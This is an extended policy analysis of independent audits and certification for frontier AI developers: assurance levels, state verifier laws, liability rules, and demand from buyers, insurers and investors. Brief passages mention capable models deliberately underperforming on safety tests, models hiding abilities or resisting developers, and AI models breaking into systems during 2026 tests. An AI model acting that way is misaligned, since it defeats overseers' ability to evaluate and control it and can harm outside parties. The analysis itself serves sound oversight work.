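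Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- models that behave in ways nobody intended
- theft of models or of users' data
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

The last two go beyond the threats the accord lists. They would also have auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions, because a model can do harm without going on sale. This matters more now that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, since outsiders cannot test a model that only employees can use.

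They propose wide access. Depending on the audit's purpose, it could include the model's inner workings, details of its training, records of how the company allocates its computing power, minutes and other governance records, and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material on its own premises to a few members of the audit team, who would sign strict confidentiality agreements. Auditors might also use AI to summarise material the company will not hand over. Directors, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted one.

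Audits also differ in how much the auditors take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of a report can tell how much confidence it deserves.

| Level | What auditors rely on | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly information from the company, often about a single system | Starting point for all frontier AI; equal to the best current practice |
| 2 | More non-public information, fewer of the company's own statements, and a study of the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
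| 3 | Fewer untested assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough direct evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The accord leaves open which level of the scale an audit must reach, so a company could satisfy it with an audit at the first level, or with something less. Two companies could both truthfully say that an independent auditor had assessed their controls, even if one auditor had spent months inside the company and the other had only read policy documents.

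An audit can also go out of date. Developers update their models and the software around them so often that a correct finding may mislead within days or weeks. Five-year certificates like MSC's would therefore suit AI models much less well than they suit fish stocks. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors state the conditions on which each finding depends, and withdraw the finding automatically once those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance at intervals, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use software to watch for changes in between.

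The proposal deals mainly with closed models, whose developers keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to themselves. Only part of it applies to models whose weights anyone can download, such as the Nemotron models from Nvidia, one of the six signatories. An auditor could check how Nvidia trains and tests a model, but Nvidia has no central control over the use of downloaded copies for the auditor to check.

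### Who can do the work

Few organisations have examined a frontier developer from the inside. METR and Apollo Research, both of which had staff among the paper's contributors, specialise in assessing what models can do and whether they deceive. Their access depends on contracts that companies negotiate one at a time and seldom publish. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can strongly influence the timing and scope of such assessments and whether the results are published.

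METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5, published in August 2025, gives an idea of the terms. METR could read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a list of questions about the model's training, but METR had to take most of the answers on trust. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report before METR published it. A year later Anthropic gave METR a private version of its Risk Report, which allowed METR to challenge the company's reasoning as well as test its models, though METR was still reviewing a document that Anthropic had written.

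Accounting and assurance firms know how to sample records, document evidence and withstand a client's objections, but most have little experience of how frontier models behave. Several are interested. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, published advice for directors in November, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). EY sells assurance, so it has a commercial interest in directors wanting more of it.

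Some firms are starting to combine the two kinds of expertise. The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, and the AI Underwriting Company now offer a joint service in which accountants examine how a company protects its customers' data and testers try out its AI agents every quarter. The service is useful to businesses that buy AI agents, but it covers much less than the accord because it does not deal with how a developer trains a model or what the model might do inside the developer's own systems.

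Auditing capacity is therefore a problem in the short run. The companies had four weeks to hire auditors after the December deadlines were published, though they had known since September that they would need them. The most qualified evaluators are small organizations, and six large clients could easily take up all their time. Brundage and colleagues list expanding the auditing profession quickly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges for their proposal. A company that cannot get an experienced evaluator may hire a large firm that learns on the job.

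### Auditors before standards

Avani Desai welcomes the accord's promise of outside checks but objects that the signatories did not define who is qualified to carry them out or what makes an auditor independent (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The accord does not, for example, bar a firm from helping to design a company's controls and then auditing them. An auditor could also agree to examine only a small part of the company's work and issue a favourable report, which customers might take as an endorsement of the whole system.

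Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and the rules she wants would favour firms like hers. They include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and outside review of auditors' work. But the history of certification supports her case for overseeing auditors. FSC and MSC both rely on a separate body, ASI, to supervise their certifiers. Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with standards approved by the government, and rules to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Such rules would also have to deal with the conflict of interest that arises because the client usually pays the auditor.

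A second objection is that the science of testing AI lags behind the models, which would be a problem even if every auditor were competent and honest. Nobody can yet perform an audit at the two highest levels, so no auditor can rule out serious deception by a determined company. Brundage and colleagues expect more capable models to be more likely to perform badly on tests on purpose, which would make them look safer than they are. An auditor might then truthfully confirm that a company had followed its testing procedure, even though the procedure had produced the wrong answer.

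These are good reasons not to read too much into the first reports, but weaker reasons to delay the audits. In many industries, rigorous independent scrutiny came only after a disaster. American nuclear operators, for example, already had a federal regulator but began inspecting each other only after Three Mile Island. Waiting for mature standards could mean waiting until after an AI disaster. Auditors also find problems they were not looking for, and those who work for several developers can carry good practice from one to another. The access that auditors get early on also tends to set what a later regulator can realistically demand. A company that has already shown its training records to an auditor will find it harder to tell a government that doing so is impossible.

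Forestry offers a precedent. The Rainforest Alliance's SmartWood programme was certifying forests by about 1990, before FSC existed, and later worked under FSC's accreditation. The people who wrote FSC's standard could build on SmartWood's early inspections. But SmartWood was run by a campaign group and wrote its own criteria, whereas the accord's auditors will begin with criteria written by their clients. This makes it more likely that weak practice will become customary.

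Brundage and colleagues regard audits as worth little without meaningful standards and strong incentives to meet them, and they warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. Publishing the scope and assurance level of each audit would take little work and would reduce that risk, because outsiders could then compare the six companies even before common standards exist. The accord neither requires nor prohibits this.

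Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a new standards authority that would certify outside auditors, and they hope to launch it in early 2027. By then each signatory should already have hired an auditor, and those auditors will have an incentive to favor certification rules that let them keep the work.

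## State-licensed private verifiers for AI

In 2026 California and Connecticut passed laws that let state agencies choose which private bodies may audit the AI industry. Supporters call the approved bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). A standards authority run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would instead give the industry a say in who audits it.

In the full version of the idea, government sets the outcomes AI companies must achieve and licenses several private bodies to check whether they achieve them. Each developer chooses one of these bodies and submits to its checks. Government can revoke the licence of a body that checks badly. It would supervise verifiers much as ASI supervises forest and fishery certifiers, but it would also set the goals, which FSC and MSC set for themselves.

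### Three versions of the proposal

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed licensed private regulators in a 2017 book and applied the idea to AI in 2019 with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that legislators and agencies cannot turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough. They argue that industry bodies can, but that nobody elected those bodies to decide how much risk the public should bear in return for faster innovation.

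They would therefore split the work between government and private regulators. Government sets an outcome, which may be a number, such as how often a bank's AI approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. The law then requires every company in the field to hire a licensed regulator, which can write detailed rules, monitor compliance and penalise breaches. Government audits the regulators against the outcome.

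Hadfield and Clark expect the regulators to compete by inventing better tools. A regulator of banks, for example, might build software that regularly samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems. They think public agencies are unlikely to build such tools. A successful regulator could also get licences in several countries, which would spread its methods without a treaty.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary system in which government authorises several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Each body could have its own technical standards and methods, and developers that opted in would have to meet a heightened standard of care. In return, they would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for harm) when users misuse their models. Consumer protection and civil rights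 laws would still apply, and developers that stayed out would face ordinary tort law.

Ball would certify companies rather than individual models because models change often. Many legal thresholds written for models also failed to cover the first models trained to reason at length. A company-wide certificate could cover models that only employees use. Ball adds that a private body could pass safety information between rival developers, who might breach antitrust law by sharing it directly.

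Fathom, a nonprofit funded by philanthropists, has promoted the idea to state legislators. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system that keeps the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate. Companies opt in to earn "a trusted signal" and more legal certainty, and each state decides how much legal protection they get.

| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | Fathom |
|---|---|---|---|
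| Must a developer take part? | Yes | No | No |
| What does the private body check? | Whether the company achieves the government's outcomes | Whether the company meets a heightened standard of care | Whether an AI system meets the government's safety outcomes |
| What does the developer gain? | Compliance with the law | Protection from tort claims over users' misuse | A seal of approval and some legal benefit |

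These proposals did not develop independently. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when his paper appeared, and Hadfield gave the keynote at a Fathom workshop in Paris in February 2026. Clark's company would be a customer of the regulators he proposes.

### California removes the legal shield

In March 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of his bill SB 813 with a plan for the attorney general to designate private bodies that would certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been an affirmative defence, so a developer could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by proving that it held a certificate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for the committee's April hearing, described the effect as civil immunity.

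The bill lost this protection in stages. In May 2025 legislators reduced the defence to a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The Senate's appropriations committee then held the bill back, and McNerney revived it in January 2026 without the presumption. The Assembly passed the final version by 67 votes to 6, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

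The enacted text of *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending them. Grounds for suspension must include misleading statements, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. A verifier may accept payment from the company it assesses, but only at market rates and never on terms that depend on the result. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) gives a reason for concern about payment. It reports that METR's inquiry into a hack of the AI company Hugging Face used credits that OpenAI had paid for.

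California's law does not require developers to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law also sets no safety outcomes, which were meant to keep elected government in control in Hadfield and Clark's model. Applicants for a license propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges whether the applicants are competent and independent. A companion measure sets up a state registry of AI auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

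### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

Connecticut's legislators first approved a pilot programme for AI verifiers in SB 5, by 32 votes to 4 in the Senate and 131 to 17 in the House. They soon replaced it with a similar section of another act, which postponed the start by three months and extended the programme by nine months. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers from 1 October 2027, and the pilot ends on 31 March 2031.

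Under the statute, verifiers help set the safety goals, which Fathom describes as the state's role. Each applicant must name the harms it will check for, define an acceptable level of risk for each, and propose measurable targets along with the data behind them. The department then approves or rejects the application. One verifier could therefore set a stricter target than another for the same harm, and developers could choose between them. Hadfield praised the pilot as a working framework, although her own proposal would make oversight compulsory.

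A developer may use a certificate as evidence in court only when a private party, rather than the attorney general or a state agency, sues over personal injury or property damage, and only if the harm falls within the scope that the state approved for the verifier. The developer may not use the certificate at all if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. A verifier may also check for data privacy harms, but the certificate would be inadmissible in a lawsuit that concerned only privacy.

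The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) originally set out a framework for verifiers under the state's information technology agency. Legislators reduced it to a study, then passed it 40 to 0 in the Senate and 84 to 14 in the House. Governor Abigail Spanberger had signed it by mid-April 2026. The act directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to consider, among other things, whether anyone can measure the relevant risks and what a framework would cost. If the commission favours a framework, it must also assess whether the state could license verifiers, according to the General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026). The commission's report was due by 1 November 2026, but no public version seems to have appeared by early December.

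The proposal has also reached the Minnesota House. Illinois will instead make independent audits mandatory for the largest developers. A bipartisan federal draft also relies on outside verification. As of December 2026, neither California nor Connecticut has an approved verifier, so nobody can yet judge the model by its results.

### One lawsuit under different liability rules

Suppose a criminal gets around the safeguards on a certified developer's model and uses it to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital loses US$40 million. It cannot find the criminal, so it sues the developer for negligence.

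If the law doesn't protect certified developers, the certificate has no special status. The hospital must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. The developer will probably argue that the criminal was responsible and that its own safeguards matched the best in the industry. The hospital's lawyers can demand internal documents and question the engineers who built the safeguards.

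Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes at the start that the developer took reasonable care. The hospital can still win, but only with evidence strong enough to overcome the certificate, such as messages showing that engineers knew of the weakness and ignored it. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because anyone suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness. The presumption would matter most when evidence is thin and a judge could end the case before trial. It would matter little if the hospital could bring a claim that did not depend on carelessness, as American law allows for some defective products.

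Under a full safe harbour like Ball's, the hospital loses if the developer shows that it held a valid certificate and that a user misused the model. Unless an exception in the statute applies, the hospital then bears the US$40 million itself. Ball's protection would not apply if the model had broken into the hospital's systems without anyone asking it to. SB 813's first version was broader because it covered harm "caused by" a certified model and did not mention misuse. This difference matters in practice because of the break-ins during AI tests in 2026.

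The liability rule also affects what a developer does after it is certified. Suppose its engineers find a weakness, and a repair costing US$1 million would cut the chance of the hospital attack by 5 percentage points. On average the repair prevents US$2 million of harm (0.05 × US$40 million), so it is worth making. But the developer saves, on average, only US$2 million multiplied by the hospital's chance of winning in court. The chances below are invented for illustration.

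| Liability rule | Hospital's chance of winning | Developer's expected saving | Does the repair pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 60% | US$1.2 million | Yes |
| Rebuttable presumption | 40% | US$0.8 million | No |
| Full safe harbour | 0% | 0 | No |

A developer may make the repair anyway to protect its reputation or its certificate. But under a safe harbour, the verifier has to insist on precautions that the threat of a lawsuit would otherwise encourage. If the verifier misses the weakness, the hospital bears the loss. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

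Supporters can reply that lawsuits are a weak safeguard. They come after the harm, and a victim may struggle to prove that a particular company's carelessness caused it. A certified developer must meet a heightened standard from the start, whether or not anybody sues. This argument depends on developers joining, and the enacted laws give them little reason to. A certificate that a jury may ignore is worth much less to a developer than immunity, so legislators who removed immunity to protect victims may also have reduced the number of companies that will submit to checks.

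### Does competition make verifiers better or laxer?

Verifiers can compete by finding more faults at a lower cost, as Hadfield and Clark hope, or by finding fewer faults. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, a summary of the Paris workshop, predicts that competition among verifiers will produce a "race to the top" in testing. But the companies buying the tests are the ones being examined, and they don't necessarily want the most rigorous test.

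Car inspections in New York State are a close parallel, because the state licenses private garages to test exhaust emissions and drivers choose which garage to use. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. The state could revoke a garage's licence, but that threat did not remove the pressure to be lenient.

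Credit ratings followed a similar pattern. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as the agency Fitch won business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, ratings rose and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. Rivalry between forest labels, by contrast, seems to have raised minimum standards, but mainly when large buyers or campaigners compared the labels. Competition helps when someone who wants a strict check can identify and reward strict verifiers.

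Supporters answer that government can fill that role by revoking licences. Connecticut's commissioner may suspend or revoke a verifier's approval if its process is ineffective or misleading, or if a verified model causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in its methods. The threat would be stronger if a verifier's clients lost their legal protection when it lost its approval, because developers would then have a reason to avoid verifiers known for leniency.

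Revoking licenses works only if the state can detect lax verifiers, and that depends on the type of harm. A bank handles thousands of transactions a day, so an agency could soon see whether one verifier's clients approve more fraud than another's. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon might cause no harm for years and then cause a catastrophe. Until then, a strict verifier and a careless one would have the same record. Hadfield and Clark concede that their approach will not suit all circumstances, and the rarest and most serious risks of frontier AI seem to be among the hardest cases for it.

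The state could instead inspect the verifiers' methods, as ASI does with forest certifiers. For AI, this would require officials who can tell a good test from a bad one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Hadfield and Clark proposed private regulators partly because governments lack technical expertise, but a government without that expertise would also struggle to supervise them. Checking a verifier's work should take fewer experts than doing it, so the problem is smaller than under direct regulation. Even so, Connecticut's department must run its pilot "within available appropriations", and the law requires an evaluation by the end of 2028, only fifteen months after the pilot begins.

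A small market also makes it harder to revoke a verifier's approval. If Connecticut approved five verifiers and the largest developers all used the same one, withdrawing its approval would leave all of those developers looking for a replacement at once. Officials might hesitate to do that, particularly since experienced evaluators are scarce. Licensing more verifiers would reduce the problem but make it easier for a developer to find a lenient one.

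Making regulation compulsory also changes the effect of competition. Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, a developer that dislikes strict checks can switch regulators but must have one. In a voluntary scheme it can also leave the scheme altogether, so even a verifier with no rivals has a reason not to ask too much.

The weak legal status of certificates in California and Connecticut may discourage lax verification. Because a certificate does not end a lawsuit, a victim's lawyers can attack the verifier's methods in front of a jury, and a lax verifier's certificate may do little to protect the developer. That gives developers some reason to pay for credible verification, though only if they expect to be sued. A full safe harbour would attract more developers, but it would remove this pressure on verifiers and leave the state to catch lax ones by itself.

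## Who would demand certified AI: customers, insurers and investors

A certificate under the California or Connecticut law gives an AI developer little protection in court, so the developer needs another reason to pay for one. In the older schemes, retailers told sawmills and fishing fleets that they would buy only certified goods, lenders wrote conditions into loans, and nuclear operators faced pressure from their insurer and from each other. Frontier AI developers also have customers, insurers and investors, but most of these want protection from their own losses, not from a catastrophe that would mainly hurt other people.

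### When joining pays

A simple rule covers most decisions to join a voluntary scheme. A firm joins when

*B* + *P* > *A* + *D*

where *B* is the profit from buyers who require the certificate, *P* is any penalty the firm avoids by joining (a boycott, a higher insurance premium, a lost lawsuit), *A* is the cost of the audit, and *D* is the cost of the delay it causes. The rule ignores conviction and habit, which may keep a firm in a mature scheme, but it is a fair guide to why firms join a new one.

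The figures in this example are invented. The timber firm makes a profit of 10 per cent on its sales and the AI developer 40 per cent. The audit delays the developer's new model by two months, and each month of delay costs it US$300 million in profit because customers move to a rival with a better model.

| Invented figures, US$ | Timber firm | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales to buyers who require the certificate | 5 million | 500 million |
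| *B*: profit on those sales | 500,000 | 200 million |
| *P*: penalty avoided | 50,000 | 20 million |
| *A*: audit | 60,000 | 10 million |
| *D*: delay | 10,000 | 600 million |
| Net gain from joining | 480,000 | −390 million |

The timber firm joins, but the developer doesn't. Delay costs the timber firm almost nothing because its trees keep growing during the audit. For the developer, delay costs sixty times as much as the audit. It would join only if the audit delayed its model by less than about three weeks, or if the buyers who insisted on the certificate spent nearly US$1.5 billion a year instead of US$500 million.

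A developer that delayed a release to get certified would lose fewer customers if its rivals had to wait too, because customers would have no newer model to move to. Each developer's decision to join a scheme therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. A scheme with only one member might never attract a second, even if it could keep its members once most of the leading developers had joined.

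A developer that can choose between certificates will prefer one that satisfies its buyers without delaying a model's release. The harm that a certificate prevents affects the developer's decision only if buyers care about it or someone makes the developer pay for it.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the company's procedures

The best-known AI certificate causes little delay because it covers a company's procedures. It is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international bodies, ISO and IEC, published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes through which an organisation controls its AI (IEC, 2023). Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts 38 controls under nine objectives. An accredited body issues the certificate, typically for three years, and does a smaller audit each year.

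Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced a certificate in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, through which it sells access to AI models from several developers. Anthropic received one for its AI management system in January 2025 (Anthropic 2025). It came from Schellman, the assurance firm whose chief executive later criticised the White House accord. AWS and Anthropic both present the certificate as reassurance for customers.

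Suppose an auditor applies the standard to a developer whose model might help someone make a biological weapon. The auditor can ask who is responsible for assessing that risk, whether it was done and what managers did about the result. But the standard doesn't limit how much help a model may give. Dhiman notes that it leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. A developer with a lenient limit can therefore pass if it follows its own procedure, and the auditor need not test the model.

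The number of companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is hard to determine. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives totals for sixteen management standards, including 96,709 certificates for information security, but no total for ISO/IEC 42001. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability in AI applications, attributes the thin evidence of adoption to the recent start of accredited certification, in 2024 and 2025. ISO published its requirements for certifiers in July 2025, after Amazon and Anthropic had received their certificates.

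For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who said that few companies adopt the international ones, although ISO/IEC 42001 is among the exceptions. Companies readily adopt standards that make products work together, such as railway gauges, but they usually adopt standards that protect third parties only under pressure from regulators, customers or public opinion. The interviewees also said that OpenAI and several other leading developers were largely absent from the committees that write the standards.

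Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should deal with "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand well, and leave "leading-edge" ones to others. ISO takes 18 to 36 months to write a standard, and its members have to reach consensus, so a test of a frontier model could be out of date before they finished. Roberts and Ziosi would therefore have ISO set general rules for managing risk, while industry groups and government AI institutes write the detailed tests those rules call for.

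Their case study was bias in language models, so it is indirect evidence about catastrophic risk, but the argument is probably stronger for catastrophic risk. Researchers have studied bias in simpler AI systems for years, but they have no settled test for whether a model would hide its abilities or resist its developer. Even general risk management methods are little used in this field so far, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

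### AIUC-1 and the product a business buys

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1 in 2025, a certificate for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for their users, such as issuing refunds or writing code. Many companies that sell these agents build them on a frontier developer's model.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | How an organisation manages its AI | A particular AI agent and its controls |
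| Who checks | A certification body with outside accreditation | Auditors accredited by AIUC, and AIUC's own testers |
| How often | Every three years, with smaller yearly audits | Every year, with technical tests each quarter |
| Evidence on catastrophic misuse | Whatever the company's own risk assessment covers | Mainly test results from the model's developer |

The last row matters most for frontier AI. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, reproduces the standard. The standard requires outside experts to test an agent at least every three months for harmful answers, invented facts and unauthorised actions. For cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the main evidence it specifies is the model developer's own test results. Monitoring users for signs of weapons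 development is optional.

The standard therefore checks most closely for harms that the buyer would suffer. A bank that uses an agent for customer service can lose money if the agent pays the wrong refund or reveals someone's account details, so it has good reason to pay for independent tests for both. It has much less reason to pay for evidence that the underlying model won't help a stranger make a weapon. The requirement may still have some effect on model developers, because a company that sells agents needs a developer willing to share its results.

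The seller also decides which agent to submit. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to check which model versions, tools and data the audit covered. He warns that sellers can meet some of the requirements on safety and wider harm to society with documents alone.

Demand for AIUC-1 certification seems to come from business customers. In *What is AIUC-1?*, Sigman (2026) reports that large companies increasingly ask their suppliers how they govern AI. Sigman gives no figures for this demand and works for Schellman, which carries out AIUC-1 audits. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has added certified companies to its public registry, which should make certification easier for buyers to check.

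AIUC tests agents that are already in use, so the seller loses no sales during the four to eight weeks an assessment takes. A delay that long would be too slow for the developer in the worked example if its new model had to wait. But testing after release also limits the certificate as a safeguard, because it doesn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous product.

### What insurers can price

An insurer has a direct interest in its customers' safety because it pays when they fail. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) cites cyber insurance, where companies with weak security may pay higher premiums or fail to get cover. AIUC applies the idea to AI agents by selling insurance to the businesses it certifies. According to Zeltser, its founders argue that this gives AIUC a reason to be strict, since it would bear losses on agents it had wrongly approved.

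An insurer's reason to demand precautions weakens as the harm grows. If a policy pays at most US$50 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an agent causes US$50 million of damage or US$5 billion. It gains nothing from precautions that would only reduce the damage from US$5 billion to US$50 million, though they would save everyone else US$4.95 billion.

Insurers also depend on their customers' losses being mostly unrelated. Tomei and colleagues note that many businesses rely on the same few AI models, so a single fault could produce claims from all of them at once. An insurer that fears this can refuse to cover AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion protects the insurer, but it can make a model safer only if customers then press the developer for assurances.

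In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law settles who is liable for harm. Both have a stake in the conclusion that markets need government help, because Hadfield proposed the licensed verifiers that Freedman's organisation, Fathom, promotes. But the history of nuclear power supports their argument. American operators share the cost of a major accident because the Price-Anderson Act requires it, and their insurer's interest in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' ratings developed under that system. Without a similar law, an AI insurer has little reason to ask about the largest risks.

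### What investors count

Tomei and colleagues also hope that investors will reward safer companies. They use a standard formula for the value that a cautious investor puts on an uncertain return:

value = *E* − *λσ*

Here *E* is the expected return, *σ* measures how widely the return might vary, and *λ* measures how strongly the investor dislikes risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI project has an expected return of US$100 million, *σ* is US$40 million and *λ* is 0.5. The investor values the project at US$80 million. If an audit halved *σ*, the value would rise to US$90 million, so the investor would pay up to US$10 million for the audit.

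In a boom, investors care less about risk. If *λ* fell to 0.1, the same audit would be worth only US$2 million to them. *E* also includes only the investor's own returns. An accident that cost outsiders billions would lower *E* only to the extent that the company had to pay for it or lost customers.

Banks that lend to a dam recover no more than their loan and interest however well the dam does, so they want it to avoid trouble. Shareholders in an AI developer can lose only what they put in, while their possible gains have no limit, so they tolerate more risk and less delay than the banks do. Lenders do finance data centres, and the Equator Principles apply to some of these projects, but the principles' conditions cover land, water and local people, not the AI a developer trains there.

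Investors may have more effect through disclosure. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in a prospectus for investors that it had met its automated-research threshold. Companies that mislead investors risk lawsuits, so they probably check such statements more carefully than those in a voluntary report. But disclosing a danger in a prospectus doesn't oblige the company to reduce it.

### Large buyers with terms of their own

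Government purchasing could create more demand for certified AI, as it did for certified timber in Britain. Dhiman reports that American agencies and procurement processes increasingly use the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) voluntary framework for managing AI risk as a baseline. Nobody issues certificates for it, so suppliers have to describe their own practices.

Governments do not always use their buying power for safety. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A model could meet both without any safeguard against helping someone make biological weapons. A military customer might prefer a model with fewer restrictions.

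Banks are a more promising source of pressure because regulators expect them to control the risks from their suppliers. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board consulted on responsible uses of AI in finance. According to AIUC's submission, the draft discusses rights to audit suppliers, outside certificates and "pooled" audits, in which several institutions share one examination of a supplier. A group of large banks could ask a developer for access that none would get alone, though they would still mainly want to know about risks to banks.

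Customers can also ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover their losses, instead of a certificate. Tomei and colleagues mention AI suppliers that offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. This may be better for the customer than an audit, but it protects people who never bought the product only by giving the supplier a reason to avoid paying claims.

### What may not carry over from timber and fish

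Demand for certified AI could arise even though most of the people a frontier model might harm are not its buyers. B&Q's shoppers did not live in the forests, but campaigners could show them what the timber trade had done there. Campaigners against dangerous AI have less to show, because the worst harms have not happened. Break-ins by AI models during tests in 2026 gave them some material, but the customer who could threaten to leave is often a software company the public has never heard of.

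Buyers of frontier AI also have less market power. A retailer could replace one sawmill with another, but a business that needs the most capable model has only a handful of suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi add that AI customers are spread across many industries, so no single group of buyers has the influence that Walmart had over fishing fleets. If every leading developer refused to join a certification scheme, buyers who insisted on a certificate would have to settle for a weaker model.

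A label also has no effect on products that are never sold. If a developer uses a model only in its own laboratories to speed up research, the model brings in no sales that depend on a certificate. In the rule, *B* is then zero, while *D* may be very large because delay would slow all the research that depends on the model. BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* notes that formal certification is less common where AI stays inside a company.

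Buyers could insist that a certificate cover every model a developer trains, including those it never sells. The FSC did something similar when it applied its policy on a firm's whole business to Schweighofer's unlabelled timber. AI certificates can be much narrower, as with the AWS certificate, which covers only four services.

Open-weight models raise a harder problem, because a developer cannot withdraw downloaded copies if a model later fails an audit. Developers outside the scheme can also keep releasing new ones. Uncertified timber remains on sale too, but forests are damaged one at a time, so certifying nine-tenths of them could protect roughly nine-tenths. If nine out of ten AI developers joined a scheme, a criminal would use the tenth developer's model. The scheme would still help if that model was less capable, because governments and defenders would have time to prepare for the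 abilities the criminal did not yet have.

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees also worried that a certificate for a language model might soon lose its value, and some, like Ball, thought it better to certify the organisation. That would also reduce delay, because an auditor who already knew a developer's controls could examine a new model during training, and the developer would not have to start over when the model was ready for sale.

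### What would make certification easier

Frontier AI has some advantages over forestry. FSC had to reach thousands of landowners and sawmills, while six companies signed the White House accord. A scheme could cover most of the leading American developers with a few contracts. Each company could also see whether the others had joined, so it would worry less about being the only one to wait. But with so few members, the scheme could hardly risk expelling any of them.

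Computing power is a second advantage. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train advanced models, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the world's computing capacity. A supplier that required a certificate would be like a bank that sets conditions on a loan. The requirement could reach developers of internal-use and open-weight models, since both need computing power.

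In the worked example, the developer would join despite the two-month delay if staying out also meant losing its supplier and that loss exceeded US$390 million, which it easily might. But suppliers make money by selling as much computing power as they can, and several also develop models themselves or own shares in developers. A joint refusal to supply uncertified companies would raise the same antitrust questions as a joint slowdown. A cloud company can end a contract, but a chip maker loses most of its influence once it has delivered the chips, much as a lender does once it has paid out the loan.

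Large business customers already have some influence, since they appear to be the main reason companies buy ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates. A cloud service that sells models from several developers, as Bedrock does, is in a similar position to a hardware chain that sells timber from many sawmills. It could refuse to offer a developer's models without a certificate that covered catastrophic risk. Campaigners would also find it easier to put pressure on a few cloud companies than on thousands of software firms.

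### Why members leave

The same rule helps explain why members leave. They have a reason to go when costs rise, buyers lose interest or someone offers an easier way to satisfy those buyers.

| Arrangement | Who left or loosened it | Likely reason | Cost of doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSC in the Canadian Maritimes | JD Irving | The firm felt shut out by the committee that wrote the standard | Loss of the label in that region |
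| MSC in Alaska | Large salmon processors | The state offered its own certificate with no logo fee | Sales to Walmart at risk until it accepted other proof |
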